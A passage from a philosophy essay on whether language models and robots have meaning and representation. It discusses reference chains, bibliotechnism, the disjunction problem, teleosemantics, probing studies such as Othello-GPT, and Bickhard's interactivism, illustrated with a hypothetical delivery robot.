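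The octopus story has turned out to be a poor prediction of how chatbots behave. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks because their training text is full of both, while the octopus had heard only two people chatting. But the argument about meaning doesn't depend on the octopus failing. Even if the octopus had given good advice by matching patterns, Bender and Koller could still say that it didn't know what the advice was about, just as Searle says of the man in the room.

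Many current models also take in images and sound, so the dictionary comparison no longer fits them exactly. Keshet replies that their grounding remains limited, citing studies in which text dominates the output and the model makes too little use of images or sound. This objection concerns how well present systems work, which engineers could improve, whereas Searle answered the robot reply by arguing that no camera would help.

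Another response is that words can have meaning through their relations to one another. Millière and Buckner discuss a version by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who point out that "perpetual motion machine" means something although it refers to nothing. On this approach, a model could learn the meaning of "and" by learning which inferences people make with it. But the same pattern of relations can hold among different things. An electronic AND-gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, has the structure of "and", but its ones and zeros could represent true and false, bright and dim, or high and low voltage. This is a serious gap for "footbridge", because knowing how the word relates to "stream" and "cross" doesn't obviously make it about bridges.

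### Reference through chains of use

People constantly talk about things they have never encountered. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke argued that a name can refer to someone through a chain of speakers, each of whom learned the name from another, going back to the occasion when that person was given it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) apply this to language models. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) adapts an example from them. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she tells her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. She has referred to him even though her only belief about him is wrong.

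Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model could refer in the same way. The words in its training text are more than shapes, because people used them to refer to things and the words carry that history of use. On this view, the octopus was also receiving words that already referred to coconuts and bears.

Kripke set a condition, however. Someone who picks up a name has to *intend* to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit her pet aardvark, she isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen see no clear argument that a language model can't have such an intention, which they think could be as slight as a general intention to go along with the linguistic community. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch suggests that a model's design serves the same purpose, because developers build models to reproduce past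 patterns of use, and this keeps later use in line with earlier use. Jessica Pepp drops the condition, pointing to cases of involuntary reference and arguing that mechanical repetition can pass a name on.

The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training doesn't connect a model to these chains. Training uses people's posts only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without caring what the books say. The essay instead attributes reference to the designers' intentions. For example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank sends an automated message to "Samuel". Nobody at the bank had either of them in mind, but the message still refers to one of them because the bank and its customers set up the system to work that way. The essay supports its description of training partly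 with ChatGPT's own answers about how it works, which are weak evidence. The comparison with counting also seems too strong, because someone who counts "and" doesn't then use the other words in the books.

Lederman and Mahowald develop a view called *bibliotechnism*, on which language models are a cultural technology like libraries and printing presses, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copies have derivative meaning. They still refer to Shakespeare because the marks on them come from marks that a person made.

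A language model produces sentences that nobody has written before, so the comparison needs refining. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that picks single words at random from a pile of text. Each word is a copy and keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to output "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence means nothing, like one formed in sand by the wind. They contrast this with a program that replaces the names in real sentences with other names. It might output "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful, because the program has kept the structure of a meaningful sentence. They argue that language models are more like the name-swapper. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish, so a model's sentences inherit both their words and their structure from its training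 text.

### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism, then raise a problem for it. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, nobody in the training data had used the name for him, so it had no earlier reference for the text to inherit. In another of their cases, a model draws a picture with typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

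Perhaps the reference comes from human intentions at some other point, but Lederman and Mahowald find a counterexample to each candidate. The intentions of people who rate a model's answers during post-training seem unnecessary, because models without that training produce names too. Developers might intend a chatbot's words to refer, but another team could build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. The user's intentions also seem unnecessary, because the same prompt could come from a random process. The remaining candidate is the reader, but if a reader's interpretation were enough, the sentence in the sand would have meaning as well. A more careful theory could require that readers gain knowledge from the words. It would still have to deal with a frog that croaks something like "rain" on nights before wet days, since that croak surely isn't an English word.

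If the model has beliefs and intentions, there is no puzzle, because it introduced the name "Marion Starlight" as a person would, by intending it to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald therefore take novel reference as some evidence that language models have attitudes, at least in the interpretationist's sense. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the name really refers to anyone when no person is involved, and they express some sympathy with the view that it doesn't.

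Suppose the mapping tool returns coordinates without names, and version C writes in its notes that the stream crossing at one pair of coordinates is "Heron Bridge". The next day, it plans a route over Heron Bridge. No map-maker ever used that name, yet it leads the robot to a particular place. This looks like reference, but a camera does something similar when it labels its newest picture "IMG_0412". We can explain the camera's label by appealing to the people who designed the labelling system. That explanation is more strained for C, because its developers may never have thought about naming bridges.

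### The argument that model outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think all these accounts credit models with too much. They argue that words have literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has the right communicative intentions, and that language models' outputs are meaningless because the models have no such intentions.

Their argument for the first premise starts with an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would judge that what she said is false, although her listeners could easily give her words a true interpretation. So her intention determines what "bat" meant. They argue that this holds for every word, because sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves and a speaker has to latch on to one of many sets of conventions.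 The intentions needn't be deliberate. It is enough that Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat and that one of these concepts explains why she spoke.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how models process text. Software splits the text into tokens without regard to meaning, and training then concerns only which tokens follow which. They also claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers, or vector, whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment, but this is true only of the first step. As Millière and Buckner explain, a model starts with a generic vector for each token and then revises it, layer by layer, using the surrounding text. By the later layers, "bat" after a sentence about caves can have quite a different vector from "bat" after a sentence about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that vectors, like marks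 on paper, could be interpreted in countless ways, and this correction doesn't affect that point.

On their account, model outputs *seem* meaningful because we pretend a competent speaker produced them. They call this "ersatz" meaning and accept that people can learn a great deal from it. A resident who reads version C's plan may correctly conclude that the parcel will come over the footbridge, even if the plan itself has no meaning.

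One objection to the photocopier comparison uses an imaginary language, English*, which has the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on the writings of English* speakers would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. This is meant to show that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility after all. But English* speakers understand their own language, so the example changes what the sentences mean without making them unintelligible. A photocopier would also produce identical copies from identical pages in the two languages, and presumably the copies of English* pages would mean what English* writers meant. So the example doesn't clearly refute the idea that a model's words inherit their meaning. It shows that the meaning they inherit depends on where the training text came from, much as the meaning of state Q depends on where the owner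 installs the machine.

### Meaning without an expectation

Even if the defenders of inherited reference are right, it does not follow that Version C expects the footbridge to be there when it outputs an instruction to cross it. On their view, "footbridge" in C's instruction has its English meaning and refers to the particular bridge at the stream, because a surveyor recorded that bridge on the map C received as input.

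If a letter contains the sentence "I expect to arrive at noon", a photocopy contains it too, and the copied sentence is still true or false of the writer, but the copier expects nothing. Inherited reference explains how a string of words can be about a bridge by tracing the words back to people. An expectation would have to be a state of C that represents the bridge as standing, and we can't learn from the history of the word "footbridge" whether C has such a state. Millière and Buckner report that Emma Borg accepts this consequence. She holds that causal links to past use are enough to give a model's outputs semantic content, but that the model still lacks the original intentionality that agency and conscious understanding require.

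An agent could also have expectations without producing meaningful words. A dog at a door may expect its owner without producing any words, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument about literal meaning doesn't rule that out. If version C has internal states that are about the crossing and guide its plans, those states might amount to an expectation even if every sentence it outputs is strictly meaningless. But their content would have to come from something other than the history of the words.

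Interpretationists can avoid this problem because they hold that C has an expectation if attributing one to it explains its behaviour well enough. Experiments on language models can test whether it does. Someone who thinks that an expectation requires original intentionality will want to know more than whether the attribution explains C's behaviour.

### Consciousness

Searle holds that a state has original intentionality, or is genuinely about something, only if it is conscious or could become conscious. The hiker's belief about the footbridge counts even while she is asleep, because she could bring it to mind. On this view, Version A's map record doesn't count, however well it guides the route, because it could never become conscious. The view is appealing partly because a conscious thought seems to come with its meaning already settled. The hiker doesn't have to observe how other people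 use her thought to know that it is about a bridge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that someone who rejects the connection between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be conscious and not understand language. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) similarly separate the two. They think we can understand beliefs and desires without assuming much about a system's inner nature, so ordinary practice gives some defeasible support for attributing them to language models. They urge more caution about attributing consciousness. If Searle is right, this division fails, because nothing could have a belief without at least the capacity for conscious thought.

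Consciousness alone, however, doesn't seem to determine what a thought is about. Two hikers in different valleys could look at bridges that are exactly alike and have experiences that match in every detail, yet each would be thinking of the bridge in front of her. Something besides experience, presumably her causal contact with that bridge, must determine which one she is thinking of.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, raises a related objection with a thought experiment about a scribe who copies hieroglyphs she can't read. She is conscious, has a goal, and knows when she has drawn a symbol badly, but the text she produces doesn't express any claim of hers that could be true or false. Krzanowski concludes that consciousness, even with goals and procedures, would not be enough to give a language model meaning of its own, and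 that the apparent meaning of a model's outputs depends on human interpretation.

The scribe shows only that a conscious system need not be conscious *of* what its symbols stand for. She isn't an example of a conscious being whose states are about nothing, since she has plenty of thoughts with original intentionality, about the birds, the ink and her supper. The man in the Chinese room is conscious too, and Searle never suggested that this would help him understand Chinese. If version C turned out to have experiences, they might be experiences of patterns in text, and the word "footbridge" could still mean no more to it than the bird means to her.

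## Misrepresentation: how an internal state can be wrong

If the robot expected the footbridge to be there, one of its internal states was false once the bridge was gone. So an account of how an internal state can be about the footbridge must also allow that state to be false.

Many things carry information but can't be false. Smoke in a forest means fire, and the rings in a stump give the tree's age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this natural meaning. Colleen's spots mean measles in this sense only if she has measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has it. Beliefs are like the sentence in this respect, so they can be false.

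Many philosophers have tried to use only causes, histories and other facts that don't already involve meaning to explain how states like beliefs get their content. If one of these explanations works, a robot's states could have original intentionality, provided they met the right physical conditions.

### A frog that snaps at pellets

A frog snaps at almost anything small, dark and moving that passes its eyes. This is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet if someone flicks one past. Let R be the state of the frog's visual system that triggers the snap. It seems natural to say that R means there is a fly, and that the pellet fooled the frog.

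According to the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. If both flies and pellets cause the frog's state R, then R represents flies or pellets, and the frog made no mistake when it snapped at a pellet. The theory therefore rules out error, because anything that causes a state counts as part of what the state represents. Jerry Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the *disjunction problem*, a disjunction being a statement with "or" in it.

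The problem also arises when nobody has made an error. If a friend's story about his childhood dog reminds you of your old cat, talk of a dog has caused your thought, so the simple theory implies that the thought is about cats or talk of dogs.

It is also unclear which cause in a chain an internal state represents. The fly reflects light, the light makes a pattern on the frog's retina, and the pattern causes R, so why does R represent the fly and not the pattern? Philosophers call this the distality problem. Roche and Sober argue in *Disjunction and Distality* that a theory of content has to solve both problems at once. They call this "the hard problem" for theories that use only causes and probabilities.

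Version B's camera software, trained on dry paths in daylight, raises much the same problem as the frog. Suppose it classifies the flooded bank at dusk as a path. If its "path" state represents whatever causes it, the state represents "path or flooded bank at dusk", and the software is correct even though the robot rolls into the water.

### Dretske's learning period

Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state gets its content during learning. Suppose a teacher trains a child to go into a certain state when she sees a dog. The teacher shows the child real dogs in good light and keeps foxes and stuffed dogs out of sight. The training ends once the child responds reliably. If a fox later triggers the state, the state still means "dog", so it is false.

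Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, since children go on using words rightly and wrongly for years. This objection doesn't apply to a neural network with frozen weights, because its developers know exactly when training stopped.

A more serious objection from Fodor is that a fox would also have triggered the state if one had wandered past on the last day of training. So we could equally say that the child had learned to respond to dogs or foxes, and that her later response to the fox was correct. If Dretske replies that the teacher meant her to learn about dogs, he makes the content of her state depend on the teacher's intentions, but his theory was supposed to explain content without relying on anyone's thoughts.

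The objection also applies to version B's camera software. If someone had added a picture of the flooded bank on the last day of training, the software would have classified it as a path. A person labelling the pictures would have marked it "water", and the training program would have adjusted the weights to fit that label. But that correction depends on the person's understanding of the labels, which makes the software's standard of correctness look derived.

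### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he first published in 1987, compares the causal links themselves. Foxes trigger the child's state only because dogs do, so if dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too. The reverse doesn't hold, because she could learn to recognise foxes and still respond to dogs. On this theory, a state S means "dog" if:

1. It is a law that dogs cause S.
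2. If anything else causes S, it does so only because dogs cause S, and dogs would still cause S if it did not.
3. This dependence holds at the present time, and is not just a fact about how the links arose.

Condition 3 deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but salivating isn't a thought about food.

The theory has trouble with things that a creature can't tell apart. A fly and a suitable pellet look the same to a frog. If we altered the frog so that flies no longer triggered R, pellets would no longer trigger it either, and vice versa. Each link depends on the other, so R fails condition 2 for "fly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't distinguish and called jade. If R instead represents small, dark, moving things, the frog is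 again correct when it responds to a moving pellet, because the pellet is one of those things.

### Millikan's selected functions

A diseased heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping blood is how earlier hearts helped their owners survive and have offspring with hearts. Such a function sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet. *Teleosemantic* theories use these functions to explain how a state can be false.

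The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Ruth Millikan's influential version, which looks at the systems that use a state, called its consumers. R's consumer is the frog's prey-catching system. This system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so the match between R and food explains why such systems spread. R therefore means that there is frog food. When a pellet causes R, R is false, even though nothing inside the frog has broken.

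On this theory, a state doesn't have to be reliable to mean something. A beaver slaps its tail on the water when it senses danger, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The splash can mean danger even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as enough past splashes were correct to explain why beavers respond to them.

Dretske also came to base content on functions, and in 1986 he discussed a case that shows how hard it can be to tell what a state's function is. Some ocean bacteria need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down to oxygen-free sediment. Someone with a bar magnet can draw them up into water whose oxygen kills them. The magnets have then misrepresented the water above if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Evolution favoured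 indicating both, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

Millikan's theory seems to favour the sediment, since that is what kept the bacteria alive. But using benefits to decide what a state represents gives odd results in other cases. Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them detect red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in a kimu means that there are no snorf around. Yet a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to see a red flag. Millikan accepts the theory's verdict, while Pietroski finds it implausible that the state doesn't represent red. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the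 indeterminacy of content has played a leading role in persuading people that the whole project of explaining content naturalistically might fail.

### Swampman

In the Swampman thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and molecules happen to assemble into an exact duplicate of Donald Davidson. The duplicate would presumably talk about philosophy and try to find Davidson's house. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so nothing in him has a function based on past selection. On a purely historical theory of content, he therefore has no beliefs, and if he takes a wrong turn, he isn't mistaken about where the house is.

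Many people find this very hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which the author's naturalistically minded colleagues gave the problem as their main reason for not adopting the theory. Supporters of teleosemantics, like many other philosophers, tend to accept that two physically identical creatures can have thoughts about different things, as when two identical hikers are thinking about different bridges. But the claim that one of the hikers isn't thinking about anything goes further.

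Copying version C's weights to another robot would not create a Swampman, because the copied weights are there as a result of what the originals did in training. But if a random number generator happened to produce an identical file, a robot using that file would plan the same routes, yet on the historical theory it would have no representations. The history therefore seems irrelevant to explaining what the robot does now. A supporter of the theory can reply that the history was meant to explain what counts as an error, and that this can't be determined from the robot's present workings.

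Cameron Buckner has proposed a forward-looking alternative. On this view, as Millière and Buckner explain, a state represents whatever the agent's own error correction would tend to make it indicate better. Swampman could learn from his mistakes, so he could have beliefs from the start. It is less obvious that a model whose weights never change could have them.

### Testing for representations in a network

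Millière and Buckner identify two conditions on which naturalistic theories of content have largely converged. The *information condition* requires a state to carry reliable information about what it represents. The *use condition* requires the information to guide what the system goes on to do. Researchers can test a neural network for both.

To choose "are" over "is" in the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table," a language model has to match the verb to the plural "keys" rather than the singular "cabinet". Does it have an internal state that represents the subject as plural?

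To test the information condition, researchers run the model on many sentences and record its *activations*, the values its units take as it processes each one. They then train a separate program, called a *probe*, to predict from the activations alone whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the probe also does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry the information.

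The model might still not use that information. Researchers test the use condition by changing the activations and observing the output. In a 2022 experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

Passing both tests is not enough to show that a state can be correct or incorrect. Suppose a model reads "The key to the cabinets" and continues with "are", and the probe classifies the state as plural. If the state's function is to track the number of the subject, the state is false. If its function is to track the number of the nearest noun, the state is true and the fault lies in how the model uses it. A simple sentence like "The key is lost" can't distinguish these functions, because the subject is also the nearest noun. This is the disjunction problem again,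 since the tests show what information the state carries and what effects it has, but not which information it is *supposed* to carry.

Once a theory of content supplies that standard, a further experiment can help explain the mistake. Millière and Buckner describe shifting the activations until the probe would classify them as singular, without changing other information. If the model now outputs "is", that is some evidence that it chose the wrong verb because it had misrepresented the subject. If the probe had already classified the original activations as singular, the error presumably arose later in processing.

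This experiment can't replace the theory, however, because changing the state to singular could have corrected the verb even if the state had been tracking the nearest noun.

### Othello-GPT

A 2023 experiment applied these methods to the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a player turns over any opposing discs that she traps between her own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model, Othello-GPT, learned to give high probabilities to legal moves.

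The Othello model could not have memorised every position, because there are far too many. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also describes a test of how well the model generalised. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained the model only on games that began with three of them. It did just as well on games that began with the fourth.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, this alone doesn't show that the model represented the board. Its activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules could have computed the board from that list.

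When the researchers edited the model's activations to change the represented state of a square, its predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, so the predictions could not simply have come from memorized games.

Millière and Buckner report that, according to later work from 2024, Othello-GPT seems to have no single consistent method for representing the board. It relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together give a reliable answer. Goldstein and Levinstein instead describe the finding as thousands of rules that lead from board positions to moves.

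If the local rules only turn boards into moves, the model might represent the board correctly and still choose an illegal move. If they also compute the board state, the model might misrepresent a square in a position where the rules conflict. Either way, finding many local rules doesn't show that the model has no representation of the board, though it bears on how coherent a world model has to be.

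It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond games. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the rules of Othello to a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. Learning those rules doesn't show that a model can represent something like a footbridge, which can fall down while the text about it stays the same.

### What training selects for

Language models don't evolve by natural selection, but many teleosemantic theories allow states to acquire functions through learning. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to selection. Weights that help reduce prediction errors tend to survive, much as useful traits do in animals. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while a training algorithm moves the weights toward lower error.

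It is harder to say which functions a model's states acquire through training. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that predicting the next token doesn't seem suited to giving those states the function of representing the world. The task concerns relations between pieces of text, and a model can succeed at it without anyone checking whether the text is true.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that post-training can supply the missing function. Millière and Buckner explain in a survey that people who rate a model's answers favour accurate ones, so training preserves internal states partly because they help the model answer accurately. On this view, whether a model represents the world depends on whether training selected its states for that function, so a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that pretraining alone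 could be enough in a formal domain like a board game.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that ordinary pretraining might also be enough, because representing the world could be a *means* of predicting text. For instance, a model that tracked facts about physics would be better at predicting the next word of a physics textbook. Many biological functions are also means to a further end. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants, but the heart has the more specific function of pumping blood, because that is how it helps.

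This seems a good answer to the claim that a model trained to predict text can only represent text. But it doesn't show which of the model's states represent the world. When guidebooks are accurate, a state that tracks bridges and a state that tracks what guidebooks say about bridges are equally useful for predicting text. When a guidebook is out of date, the second state is more useful for predicting what it says.

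Post-training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If raters wrongly believe that a bridge is standing, the model does best by agreeing with them. Rewarding the model only when a robot reaches the other bank would connect its states more directly to the bridge.

On theories that base function on recent selection, a relatively small stage of training could determine whether a model's states are about the world, because a trait can change its function without changing much in structure. Penguins' flippers, for example, descend from limbs that natural selection favoured for flight, but they no longer have that function. Similarly, a state that first helped a model to predict text could acquire the function of tracking facts if post-training kept it because it tracked them.

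### Being wrong outside training

On functional accounts, a network's states can still represent something when the network meets conditions outside its training. In the same way, the frog's state still means "food" when a pellet causes it, although pellets played no part in the history that gave the state its function.

Suppose version B's camera software learned by driving, and the training program reinforced its "path" state when the robot then crossed the ground ahead. The state succeeded in training because the ground could support the robot, just as food explains the success of the frog's state. If a flooded bank at dusk now triggers the "path" state, the state still has the function of indicating ground that the robot can cross. It therefore falsely represents the bank as crossable, even though the software is running exactly as it did before.

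Functional accounts don't always settle the matter so clearly. If the software learned only from labelled pictures in which every path was pale and everything else was dark, the function of its "path" state might be to track paths or to track pale surfaces. The floodwater might look pale because it reflects the evening sky, in which case the state is false only if its function is to track paths. As with the bacteria and their magnets, the history may not determine which function the state has, and so whether it is false.

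The missing footbridge raises a similar question about version C. When the model processes the old map in its context, it goes into a state that leads it to plan a route over the bridge. That state is correct if training gave it the function of tracking what the map shows, since the map does show a bridge, but false if its function is to track what is at the stream. In either case, a probe might classify the state as "bridge", and editing it to "no bridge" might change the route. To tell which function the state has, we would need to know why training kept it.

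## Errors that the agent itself can detect

An engineer with version C's training records might work out why training kept the state that led version C to plan a route over the missing bridge, and so whether that state was false. Version C can't do this, because it has no record of how its states arose, and neither can a frog, which knows nothing of its evolution. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, thinks this is a serious fault in theories that make error depend on history. He holds that a state is a representation *for* a system only if the system itself could find out that the state was wrong.

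An agent may be unable to test its picture of the world for several reasons, and not all of them show that it lacks expectations. So we can't conclude about machines in general that an agent that can't do such tests expects nothing and is only running a program.

### What "cannot check" might mean

Version A can't check its map because it gets no feedback: nothing that happens at the stream has any effect on it.

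Suppose an engineer gives A a camera that photographs the stream and saves the pictures to a disk. A now gets feedback but doesn't compare it with anything. The pictures show two bare banks, but the next morning the planner searches the same map and outputs the same route.

Sceptics also make a more general objection, that any agent, including a person, can compare a representation only with other representations and never with the thing itself. A courier who doubts whether her map is right about a bridge can walk down to the stream and look, but she is then comparing the map with what she sees, which is another representation. If she doubts her eyes and feels for the planks with her foot, she is comparing sight with touch.

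A camera would give A feedback, and a few lines of code would add the comparison it lacks. No engineering could meet the sceptic's demand, which would also rule out the courier's expectations. So if A's isolation is a reason to deny that it expects anything, the reason must be that it lacks feedback or a comparison.

It also matters that Version A is unable to find out that it is wrong not just on one occasion but at all. A man who posts a letter and dies that night never learns whether it arrived, but he still expected it to arrive, and he was able to find out when he was wrong about such things.

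### Bickhard's argument

Bickhard calls his view *interactivism*. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A representation must be capable of being true or false.
2. It is a representation for a particular system only if it can be true or false for that system, and not just for somebody looking on.
3. It can be false for the system only if the system could detect that it is false.
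4. If a state represents something merely by corresponding to it, the system can't detect that the state is false.
5. A system can detect that one of its actions did not turn out as indicated.
6. So indications of how actions will turn out can be representations for a system, and states that merely correspond to things cannot.

The second step excludes cases like the footbridge symbol on A's map. The symbol is false for the delivery firm, whose staff know what it stands for and can go and look, but for A it is only an item that the search program uses.

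The fourth step applies to version B's camera software, which went into its "path" state in front of a flooded bank. To detect this error, the software would have to compare what the state is supposed to respond to with what it is responding to now. But the state is the software's only information about what is in front of the camera. Bickhard raises the same objection to theories based on evolutionary history. A frog that snaps at a pebble can't check what its detectors evolved to detect and conclude that it has made a mistake.

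Bickhard also has a counterexample to Fodor's theory, which holds that false uses of a state depend on true ones but not the reverse. A transmitter molecule docks on a receptor at the surface of a cell and sets off activity inside. A poison with a similar shape can set off the same activity, but only because the transmitter can, so the dependence runs in one direction, as Fodor requires. But Bickhard thinks the poison only interferes with how the cell functions, and that the cell represents nothing here, truly or falsely.

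Bickhard also cares about error detection because he thinks learning in general depends on errors that the learner can detect, since a system can't correct an error that makes no difference to it. In *Robots and Representations*, he writes, "Only anticipations can be falsified; therefore only anticipations can be learned."

### A robot with pointers

If a robot had to represent the far bank before it could anticipate getting there, Bickhard would be explaining representation by means of representation. He avoids this by using *pointers*. A pointer is a stored address that a program follows to reach some other part of its own memory. In Bickhard's design, a pointer to a procedure is joined to pointers to the internal states in which the procedure should end. Version B could work like this at the missing bridge, with the details made up for illustration:

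1. B arrives at the bank. Because the map shows a crossing there, the program adds a pointer to a procedure called CROSS to its list of things the robot can do now. The list also has a pointer to DETOUR.
2. CROSS comes with a pointer to a memory cell that contains 0. The cell changes to 1 if the sensors register twelve metres of forward progress.
3. The program selects CROSS, because the state it should end in serves the delivery and the route is shorter.
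4. The robot drives into the barrier. The sensors register no progress, and CROSS runs out of time.
5. The program follows the pointer to the cell and finds a 0. It takes CROSS off the list and selects DETOUR.

None of these parts has to be about a bridge. A pointer leads to a cell as a railway junction leads to a siding, and the program only has to test whether the cell contains a 1. Even so, by setting up the indication, B has in effect taken the stream to be a place where CROSS will end with a 1. The robot has no list of what this would require, such as a firm surface with nothing in the way. Bickhard says the robot represents these conditions *implicitly*, as things its action presupposes.

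He says that a frog represents the possibility of flicking its tongue and eating, not the fly. On his account, B similarly represents only the possibility of getting across. The map record helped to set up that indication, but it isn't itself a representation for B.

Bickhard thinks that a system could come to represent objects by linking many such indications. A child can look at a toy block, drop it, throw it or chew it, and each of these possibilities indicates that the others are available. The whole set remains available if she moves the block or puts it in the toy box, but not if someone burns it. A robot might represent a footbridge in this way if it could cross from either side, look at the bridge from upstream and come back to it tomorrow, and if finding one of these impossible made it revise the others. B can choose only between CROSS and DETOUR, so it is far from being able to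 do this.

### Answering the sceptic

In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard rejects the idea that all representations are *encodings*. His model of an encoding is Morse code, in which three dots stand in for the letter S and borrow their content from it. One code can stand in for another, but the chain has to end somewhere, as with derived intentionality. If it ends in another encoding, we can say only that this encoding represents whatever it represents, which gives it no content. Using a version of the distality problem, Bickhard also claims that the chain can't end in a state that merely corresponds to something. A state caused by a table also corresponds to the light from the table, to the making of the table, and eventually to the supernova that produced its atoms.

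In *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, Bickhard uses the sceptic's argument that if we have access to the world only through encodings, we can check our encodings only against other encodings, and so we have no reason to think that any of them are accurate. Unlike most philosophers, who look for a flaw in this argument, Bickhard thinks it is valid but applies only to encodings. Since he finds it absurd that we have no accurate representations of the world, he concludes that our basic representations aren't encodings.

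Checking an anticipation is supposed to escape the circle because B compares two values inside the robot, the one a cell should have and the one it does have, without looking at the world. The value the cell ends up with depends partly on what is at the stream, so the robot can detect that something is wrong without a separate view of the bridge.

This explains how a machine could register an error at all, which is what Bickhard needs, but it is a weaker answer to the sceptic than it first appears. If CROSS had ended with a 1, B's indication would have been correct, because it indicated only that CROSS would end that way. A brain in a vat that received the right signals could have many correct anticipations of this kind. The courier believes something stronger, that there is a bridge over the stream, and the sceptic can still ask how her successful crossings show that.

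### Being wrong without finding out

The third step of the argument is the easiest to doubt, because Bickhard seems to confuse having a state that can be wrong with having some way of monitoring it. The address on a letter can be wrong even if the post office never sends the letter back. A person can also have a false belief that she will never be able to correct. The courier may falsely believe that a heron stood on this bank one morning in 1750, and nothing she does will ever turn out badly because of it.

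He can say that the address on the letter is wrong only for people who read addresses. The heron is a harder case, but he asks only that error be "at least potentially" detectable, and he thinks that complicated representations develop out of simple ones. So he could say that the courier has the ideas of a heron, a bank and a morning only because she has had countless anticipations that could have failed. This seems reasonable, but it changes the requirement. A system now has to be able to detect *some* of its errors, and a particular state can be false for it even if it could never detect that error. Version A still fails, because it can detect none. But B's record of a bridge it will never visit may now count as false for B, if that record is connected in the right way to things B can test.

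The point about learning doesn't justify the stricter requirement. Perhaps an animal can learn only from errors that it can detect, but an old animal that had stopped learning could presumably still get things wrong.

The pointers show that B doesn't have to represent the far bank to register that CROSS has failed, but they don't explain why a 0 in the cell is a *failure*. Physically, the 0 is just the state of a piece of memory, and it counts as a failure only if CROSS was supposed to end with a 1. Bickhard accepts that he needs an account of what things are supposed to do. In *The interactivist model* (2009), he treats representation as one kind of function. He criticises Millikan for explaining functions by history, so he can't appeal to the robot's history. He says instead that a part serves a function if it helps to keep the whole process going, as a flame's heat helps to keep the flame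 alight. On this account, the heart of a lion that popped into existence a moment ago would serve a function, so Bickhard avoids the difficulty about Swampman. But it isn't clear that getting a parcel across a stream helps to keep a delivery robot going.

### A thermostat and a loose sensor

A simple thermostat doesn't pass Bickhard's test because nothing in it indicates what the boiler should achieve. If the boiler breaks down, the thermostat registers that the room is cold, but not that turning on the boiler has failed to warm it, so it leaves the boiler switched on all night.

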